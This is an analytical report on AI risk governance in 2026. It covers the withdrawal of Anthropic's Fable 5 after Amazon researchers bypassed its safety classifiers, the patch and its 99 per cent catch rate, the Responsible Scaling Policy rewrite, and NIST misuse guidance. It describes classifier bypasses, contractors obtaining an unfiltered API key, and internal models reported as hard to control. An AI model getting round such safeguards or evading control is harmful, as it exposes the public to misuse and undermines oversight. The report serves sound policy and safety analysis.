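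The officials had some reason for alarm. Anthropic had been warning since April that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was such a model with classifiers around it. Two days after the launch, the head of a major technology company told the White House that his researchers had bypassed the classifiers. Anthropic knew that a narrow bypass is very different from a universal one, but an official would have had difficulty judging the difference in an afternoon.

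### What the bypass gave away

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's statement on 12 June made the finding sound a little milder than it was, because it mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and left out the exploit code. The fuller account of 30 June mentions the code.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. According to The Decoder, Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said it described defensive work and not a jailbreak, and considered the government's response wildly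 disproportionate.

The published comparison is strong evidence that the material in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the bypass could have done on harder targets. Flaws that every model can find don't show which model is the most dangerous, and Fable's underlying model is much better than Haiku at finding flaws that other tools miss. Anthropic says the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work, which its safeguards had blocked as a precaution. That may well be right, but the comparison doesn't test it.

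Since September, Anthropic has let users look for software vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, although it still sends requests to write exploits to a weaker model. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June by bypassing a safeguard was therefore available to any customer less than three months later.

### The return

Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the report with the government, Amazon and others. It trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in the report and said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, the model might give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

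Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 26 June the government approved access for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The government evidently gave more weight to knowing who the users were than to classifiers.

On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

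The 19 days between withdrawal and return are a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can patch, because the review, the government's tests and the negotiations also had to finish. In 2025 Anthropic could retrain and evaluate a classifier in under three hours, so even if deployment took days, it might have had a patch ready well before the end of June. Without the order, Anthropic would probably have patched the bypass while Fable stayed on sale.

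### What the safeguards cost users

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no figure, so the size of the patch's effect is unknown. The overall effect of the safeguards on performance is easier to estimate for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* includes one coding benchmark on which the company also ran Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards.

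| Model | Score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% |

Fable 5.1's score was about 92 per cent of Mythos's. When the safeguards were triggered, Opus 4.8 handled cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 handled biology tasks, which Anthropic says probably lowered Fable's results. Some of the 5.1-point gap may also be due to chance, since Anthropic reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on a related science benchmark.

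Fable 5 scored ten points below Opus 5, which Anthropic places in a less capable class. Fable 5's heavier safeguards may explain part of the gap, but Opus 5 is also newer. A score for Mythos 5 would separate these two explanations, but the table does not include one.

An average also doesn't show that the safeguards affect some users much more than others. A programmer whose work never resembles hacking may notice no difference, while someone who maintains login software could get the weaker model several times a day. The loss in performance can also be larger when no other model takes over. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

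Anthropic says that users of its coding tool can expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards than from the previous ones on Fable 5. Elsewhere on the same page, it describes this as 60 per cent fewer false positives, which is a slightly different measure. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that allows vulnerability searches, and part comes from a more accurate classifier.

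The 60 per cent cut in interventions is presumably measured against the classifier that Anthropic installed after the June order. If so, users of Fable 5.1 face fewer interventions than users did at launch, unless the June patch raised them to more than 2.5 times the launch level. (A 60 per cent cut leaves 0.4 of the previous number, and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.) The extra false alarms from the patch were therefore probably temporary.

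Customers also disliked the 30-day retention rule. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system under which business customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and by default do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without any data retention. This improves privacy, but Anthropic had justified the rule in June as a way to study and fix jailbreaks, and in the meantime it has less traffic in which to find new ones.

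### MANAGE 2.4 in practice

In its Playbook guidance for MANAGE 2.4, NIST distinguishes between superseding a system or component, which means bypassing it, and deactivating it. Fable 5 was both superseded and deactivated.

| Suggestion under MANAGE 2.4 | What happened with Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Supersede the system or a component | Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests |
| Deactivate the system | Anthropic ended all access on the evening of 12 June |
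| Have backup systems ready | Other Claude models stayed available |
| Preserve materials for later review | Anthropic was already keeping Fable traffic for 30 days |
| Review the root cause | Anthropic examined Amazon's report with Amazon and the government |
| Set criteria for redeployment | Nobody published any in advance |

The shutdown worked, and it was quick for a model that Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people. The developer Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a request about once a minute. The script got its last answer just before 9:58 pm Eastern time and its first error at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after Anthropic received the written order.

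Opus 4.8 takes over automatically when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, but it did not do so when the whole model was withdrawn. On 12 June, Willison's script failed with an error message that recommended Opus 4.8. Any business that had built Fable into its software would have had to switch models itself, on a Friday night. NIST advises organisations to plan for how even a temporary shutdown would affect those who depend on a system, and an automatic switch for the whole model would have been an obvious precaution.

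The withdrawal closely fits one of NIST's reasons for deactivation, that the feasible mitigations do not meet legal requirements. Blocking only foreign nationals would have met the order, but Anthropic could not do it. NIST also lists risks that exceed the tolerance threshold. The risks did not exceed Anthropic's own threshold, since it considered the bypass minor and had refused to withdraw the model voluntarily.

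The root-cause review is only partly public. Anthropic explained where the bypass fell relative to its safety margin and what other models could do, but not why thousands of hours of testing before launch missed what Amazon's researchers found within about two days. The testers may have been looking mostly for universal jailbreaks, but this is a guess.

Because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe class as soon as it had confirmed a jailbreak's severity. Its only example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. If the class is that narrow, the promise applies mostly after the harm has begun.

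The missing redeployment criteria matter most, because without them outsiders can't tell whether 99 per cent was a target the government had set, a result it found good enough, or a number that played little part in the decision.

### 99 per cent of one technique

The 99 per cent figure measures how well the new classifier recognises one technique. A high figure is to be expected, since Anthropic trained the classifier for that purpose.

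Even for that technique, an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In practice attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones. Triggering a classifier 99 times also gives Anthropic good reason to look at the account. If Anthropic is right that the answers that still get through are too vague to help, the attacker gains little from persisting.

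Altered versions of an attack are a bigger worry. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, the best defence removed 99.6 per cent of successful attacks of the kind it had seen and 93.6 per cent of the altered ones. The share that survived was 16 times larger for altered attacks (6.4 per cent against 0.4). If the same ratio held for Fable 5, a technique that now works 1 per cent of the time would work about 16 per cent of the time once altered. This estimate is very rough because the models, classifiers and attacks were all different, but a patch could plausibly work much less well against altered versions of a technique than against the original.

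The figure provides almost no evidence about methods that nobody has reported yet. The tests before launch and the experience since then are more useful for those. By September, Anthropic had still found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5. It would help to know how many jailbreaks people report each month, how serious they are and how long each goes unfixed. A fall in reports would be encouraging only if testers were still trying as hard.

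The patch counts as mitigation in NIST's sense because it makes one route to misuse much less likely to work. How much total risk it removed depends on how dangerous that route was. According to Anthropic, the route was hardly dangerous. If so, the patch reduced the risk very little, and the main reason for it was to get the model back on sale.

### When the government sets the tolerance

Under MANAGE 1.3, NIST's Playbook tells organisations to follow any regulatory requirements for applying risk tolerances. A limit set by a government is therefore consistent with the framework. The order against Fable came from the Commerce Department, which NIST is part of.

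There is also a good argument for letting a government block unsafe deployments. Unlike Anthropic, governments answer to at least some of the people who would suffer from a cyberattack. Anthropic agrees that the government should have this power, provided that it acts through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The June order stated neither a limit on risk nor a way to meet one, so companies had no known limit to work to. Anthropic objected that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. That would be true if the government tolerated no known bypass at all. But it let Fable return with a classifier that blocked somewhat less than 100 per cent of attempts, so it accepted some risk of bypass, though other developers still can't tell how much.

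In NIST's terms, Anthropic had chosen to mitigate the risk, and the order forced it to avoid the risk for 19 days. Avoidance carried its own risks, because defenders who used Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access along with everyone else, though other Claude models remained available. Moussouris wrote that if national security was the goal, "this is an own goal against us". When the government lifted the controls, it in effect accepted the remaining risk on the public's behalf, without describing that risk.

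The order was also hard to reconcile with the administration's stated policy. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that President Trump's 2 June executive order on advanced AI called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers have more reason to comply with a voluntary request when they have just seen what happened to a competitor that refused one. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

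Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test the fixes. These commitments could prevent a repeat of the June withdrawal, because officials who have already tested a safeguard can better judge a report that someone bypassed it. But they don't replace a published threshold, and they bind only Anthropic.

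The episode could also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers reported theirs to Anthropic promptly, as a developer would want, and within days the finding had led to the model's withdrawal for all users. A tester whose business runs on Claude might hesitate to report the next one. To encourage reports, Anthropic opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

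## Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite and the option of not deploying

The export-control order of June 2026 forced Anthropic to avoid a risk that it had chosen to mitigate. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy could also have required it to avoid the risk, until the policy was rewritten that year. Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The version it published on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic has since chosen to hold models back, though the policy did not require it to.

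### A standard with avoidance behind it

Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause if a model crossed a capability threshold and the matching safeguards, such as the ASL-3 standards, were not in place. In NIST's terms, Anthropic planned to mitigate the risk and committed to avoiding it if mitigation fell short.

The commitment had an exception, which Williams and Freund of the policy institute GovAI trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy allowed this if another developer would soon pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

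### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason, given in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

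Unclear thresholds were another reason. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

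The argument about competitors is sound but limited, because every developer can use it. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one stops, the total falls from about 5 per cent to about 4, or hardly at all if attackers move to the other four models. Each developer can therefore conclude that stopping would achieve little, and if all five do, the total stays at about 5 per cent.

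The argument is also weakest for a model that is well ahead of its rivals, because an attacker who can't get that model has no equally capable alternative. It applies more to training than to release. A company that stops training may fall behind in research, whereas one that delays a public release mainly loses revenue and can keep studying the model. Anthropic could have dropped the promise to pause training and kept a narrower one about release.

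### Promises, recommendations and a moved threshold

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it.

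The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises to do itself is wider for novel weapons. It recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably, and probably security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights. It promises only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers.

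Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. Since version 3.3, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic said the new wording better tracked the threat that concerned it. The new threshold is broader in one way, because it covers weapons as destructive as COVID-19, while the old one required far greater damage. But The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic thought its models might significantly help the relevant attackers, although they did not meet the new threshold. They may well have met the old one, which would not have stopped a release but would have obliged Anthropic to extend its protections.

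The policy also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that at least matched all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological classifiers. If so, Anthropic improved its testing without a binding rule requiring it.

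Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

### What remains of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) omits the seven criteria of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which used to be a condition of release. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that it now uses AI Safety Levels only to describe protections it already has, because listing specific controls for future capabilities had proved "overly rigid".

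What remains is the promise to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections, which include:

- classifiers at least as robust as the initial Constitutional Classifiers;
- access controls for trusted users whom Anthropic exempts from the classifiers;
- red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to assess the threat of jailbreaks;
- a number of security controls.

Anthropic may change the specifics if the measures stay at least as robust. The list omits offline monitoring and rapid patching, though it may not be meant to be complete. The thresholds no longer mention radiological or nuclear weapons. This changes little in practice, because the ASL-3 classifiers on Claude Opus 4 never covered them.

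Williams and Freund read the promise as unconditional, and its wording supports them. However, Anthropic says in a footnote that this column of its table is an overview of commitments from elsewhere in the policy and related documents. The closest commitment elsewhere in the policy is looser. Once Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, and it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Anthropic could therefore weaken a classifier somewhat and still comply by reporting the change afterwards. The policy also sets no consequence for breaking the promise, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause.

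Outsiders would have trouble checking the promise anyway. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it published no catch rate that could be compared with those of its 2025 classifiers. When it first made the promise in February, the blocking classifiers were not running on its contractors' platforms.

### The Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it has to assess "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". It then has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk.

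The report of 14 August covers the period up to 15 July. Its most important evidence on misuse concerns the contractor platforms. To find out whether anybody had exploited the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message sent through these platforms, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

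The review was weaker on the red-teaming transcripts, where staff read only a random sample of 30. An attacker hired by a vendor as a red-teamer could have asked dangerous questions as part of the job. If one of the 378 transcripts came from a real attacker, and the sample was drawn from those 378, staff had about an 8 per cent chance of reading it.

Anthropic also disclosed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

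The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the old policy, they had to share their decision before going ahead. The board and the Trust must now explicitly approve a decision to proceed only if it depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway.

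An outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The Trust has also been able to request a review since April, but it had not done so as of August, according to The Next Web.

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research, with access to a private version and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This access therefore allowed an outsider who had seen the evidence to disagree publicly on an important point. The section on biological and chemical weapons needs the same kind of outside review, because its redactions are the riskiest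 for outsiders to take on trust.

### Closer to acceptance, further from a limit

| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Test for going ahead | The safeguards meet the standard that the capability triggers | The benefits justify the remaining risk |
| If safeguards fall short | Hold back or withdraw the model, unless the exception for competitors applies | No set consequence in most cases |
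| Record of residual risk | Not among the ASL-3 criteria | Required for each threat |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk is central |

The Risk Reports come much closer to NIST's idea of documenting accepted risk than the old standard did. Anthropic's "leftover risk" is nearly the same as NIST's "risk remaining after risk treatment", and Anthropic publishes its assessment, while MANAGE 1.4 requires only a record. A pass-or-fail standard also leaves little room for corrections. Anthropic had declared the ASL-3 standard met while the contractor gap was open. The Risk Reports gave it an obvious place to admit the mistake and correct February's risk rating.

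But NIST also expects an organisation to have a risk tolerance, and MEASURE 2.6 allows deployment only if the risk is within it. Anthropic's comparison of risks with benefits sets no maximum risk, since a large enough benefit could justify any risk. The February report has about four pages on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, and less than one on the overall risk assessment and the risk-benefit determination. These benefits come more from the company's existence than from any particular model, so they would count in favour of almost any release.

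Under the new policy, Anthropic could also acknowledge that the risk is high and still proceed, on the grounds that competitors would create the same risk anyway. NIST advises that work "should cease" when risks are unacceptable, with no exception for what competitors would do.

Risk Reports don't determine whether a model is released either, because Anthropic publishes them on a schedule rather than with each release. It must still publish a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model. The rewrite therefore improved Anthropic's documentation of residual risk under MANAGE 1.4 but weakened the rule it used under MANAGE 1.1 to decide whether to proceed.

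### When competitors' safeguards matter

Anthropic still commits to delaying a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with highly capable models can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but it does not commit to delaying a model to do so.

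None of this requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, the situation it gave as its reason for the rewrite. Under its clause on rivals, OpenAI starts with its full requirements and must announce publicly if it relaxes them, whereas Anthropic starts with fewer requirements and adds more if its competitors do.

"Highly capable" also has a narrow meaning. It refers to the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic would cross if, for example, AI doubled the pace of AI progress. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). A model that could help thousands of novices make biological weapons would not count as highly capable unless it also crossed this threshold.

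According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable, and so whether the commitments to delay apply yet.

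### The argument over the dropped commitment

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Publishing a report that admits to high risk will probably bring less public scrutiny than breaking that commitment would have. They also worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return.

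They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which they already thought unlikely. Or it could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred an honest policy to either, though they still objected that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Among other things, they suggested requiring the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability, which would add little burden.

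Harsher criticism came on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped commitment among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The statement also accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, so a signature doesn't show how much the dropped commitment mattered to the person signing.

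Anthropic responded to concerns about pausing in version 3.1 by clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Every company has this freedom, and outsiders can't rely on it as they could on a promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went somewhat further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a much higher bar than inadequate safeguards on one model.

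Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that the standard Anthropic offers the industry as an example is "still woefully inadequate". Yet he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects. He disagrees with Amodei mostly about whether careful engineering will still be enough for much more capable models.

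### Models that stayed inside

Anthropic continued to use avoidance after its policy rewrite dropped the promise to do so. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public six weeks after the rewrite. In the August report, it disclosed that it had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Safety may not have been the reason for withholding Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that the model might be too dangerous, speed up competitors, or be specialised for internal work.

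Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. The unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be released safely, according to Axios. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

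Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and that this had delayed some launches (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The pause is avoidance in NIST's sense, at least of the risk from public misuse, and the old policy would have required it if the classifiers fell short of the standard.

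Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to secure the weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). These aims have less to do with misuse by customers.

The delays count against the claim that a company in a race would lose too much by waiting, although six weeks is short and Anthropic chose the timing itself. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not punish the company for the delay.

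Keeping a model internal avoids only some of its risks. The public can't misuse the model, but an employee could, a thief could steal it, and the model itself could cause harm while working on the company's systems. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It has begun to restrict one internal use by waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Risk Reports must also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did, a requirement that Williams and Freund count among the best parts of the rewrite.

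Under the old policy, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards met a published standard, however loosely worded. Amodei tied the November pause to better classifiers, but the policy has no test for how much better they must be before Anthropic can end the pause.

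## How NIST's misuse guidance, new laws and independent graders judge the safeguards

Anthropic will decide for itself when its classifiers are good enough to end the pause it announced in November 2026, but outsiders have been working on standards for such decisions. NIST has drafted guidance on misuse, several governments now require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and researchers have graded what the developers published.

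### A misuse guide that is still a draft

The AI RMF covers every kind of AI system and has little on people who try to get past safeguards. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) deals entirely with them. A foundation model is a large model with many uses. It is dual-use if it performs, or could easily be made to perform, very well at tasks that seriously threaten public safety, such as designing weapons. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST suggests using it alongside the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), the framework's 2024 companion for generative models.

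NIST published a first draft of its misuse guidance in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, with comments open until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Werner (2024) still called it a draft in a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*. NIST wrote the guidance partly to carry out an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order five days after the second draft came out, which may help explain why the guidance stalled.

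NIST has since moved on to the narrower subject of uplift, the extra ability that a person gets from a model. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the agency asks for comments by 22 February on a draft about measuring it.

AI 800-1 has seven objectives, which NIST breaks down into 20 practices:

| Objective | In plain words |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Before training, work out who might misuse the model, how, and with what result. |
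| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Match safeguards to the expected capabilities, and plan what to do if they prove inadequate. |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | Guard the weights against thieves and insiders, where the risk calls for it. |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test what the model can do, and have people attack its safeguards. |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | Show that the safeguards work, assess the remaining risk, and decide how to release the model. |
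| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Detect misuse, handle incidents, and protect and reward people who report flaws. |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Publish regular reports, and share verified cases of misuse. |

NIST lists example safeguards in an appendix. All the main safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI use appear there or under Objective 6, including classifiers backed by human review, limits on users who break the rules, and restrictions that reserve the riskiest capabilities for users who are less likely to misuse them. NIST also suggests rolling a model back to an earlier version, or withdrawing it, if the risk of misuse proves extreme. The last item on the list is delaying a model's development. Under MANAGE 1.3 that would count as avoiding the risk, so NIST uses "mitigate" more broadly here than in the AI RMF.

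### What AI 800-1 adds, and what it leaves open

NIST's misuse guidance tells developers to establish that a safeguard works before relying on it, and warns that safeguards are often "brittle" and methods for testing them are still immature. Testers should know at least as much about the system as a real attacker would. If they have less time or expertise, the developer should compensate, for example by giving them extra access or splitting a hard task into parts. The UK AI Security Institute had this kind of extra access when it tested ChatGPT agent.

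NIST also recommends considering tests of the model both with and without its safeguards. Outer safeguards can hide a weakness in the model's own refusals, as SecureBio found when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some of NIST's advice would have helped with later failures. For models that pose severe enough risks, NIST suggests applying the model's other safeguards to all employee interactions, and it mentions contractors as a source of misuse. Four months after NIST published this, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and left the blocking classifiers off on its contractors' platforms. NIST also suggests drills for urgent cases of misuse. In a drill for withdrawing a whole model, Anthropic might have discovered that Opus 4.8 would not automatically take over from Fable 5.

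A developer should also consider a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk it estimates before release and the risk the model may pose in use. The buffer should be larger for more severe or less certain risks. Anthropic and OpenAI both left such a margin when they applied strict safeguards to models that might not have needed them. But NIST also wants the margin to allow for what attackers learn after release, and neither company has published a figure for that.

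NIST advises sharing details of safeguards up to the point where this would make them ineffective. That partly settles how much to publish when attackers may be among the readers, which the AI RMF leaves open. The advice supports Anthropic's decision to redact its ranking of weapon routes, but it gives OpenAI less reason to withhold the minimum recall for its reasoning monitor, since an attacker could do very little with that number.

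AI 800-1 is less helpful on whether to release a model at all. Under its guidance, a developer that can't adequately manage the risk should "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed". That is less strict than the AI RMF, under which work on a system with unacceptable risks "should cease". It also seems less strict than the first draft, which, according to Werner, aimed partly to ensure that developers managed misuse risks before deploying a model.

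In its first draft, NIST told developers to determine acceptable levels of misuse risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NIST Issues AI Risk Management Guidance*. The second draft also lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, with an increase in expected benefits among the factors that can change that tolerance. A developer could therefore accept more risk from a more useful model and still follow NIST's advice. Anthropic's current policy of weighing benefits against the remaining risk fits this approach well.

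### The moving baseline

NIST applies AI 800-1 only to marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, including existing models. A case involving Fable 5 supports this limit. Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards, but the material they obtained was also available from Claude Haiku 4.5, so the safeguards had not been protecting anyone from it.

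Measuring a model's added risk against the best model already on sale can hide a large total increase, because the baseline rises with every release. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 per cent of would-be attackers could finish some dangerous project, and that each new model raises this by half a percentage point. After ten models, 6 per cent could finish it, yet each developer could truthfully report that its own model had added only half a point.

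A fixed baseline avoids this. Anthropic compared Opus 4 with the tools of 2023, and OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, so the tenth model in the example would show an increase of five points. On this question, the two companies' rules are stricter than NIST's draft. However, a developer with a fixed baseline may block help that anyone can get elsewhere. That seems acceptable for biological weapons, where few people have a legitimate need for the blocked help, but it is harder to defend for routine security work.

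### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but the largest developers increasingly have to publish their own frameworks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to large frontier developers. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a provider can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice.

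The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the three state laws:

| Law | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | For developers with annual revenue over $500 million: publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
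| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to New York's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

Under the EU Code, a developer must give the EU's AI Office its safety framework, which has to meet criteria set out in the Code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes these requirements and California's SB 53, which applies to models that a company uses only internally as well as those it releases. Under SB 53, developers must also describe how they take national and international standards into account, which gives the AI RMF an indirect role in law even though it is voluntary.

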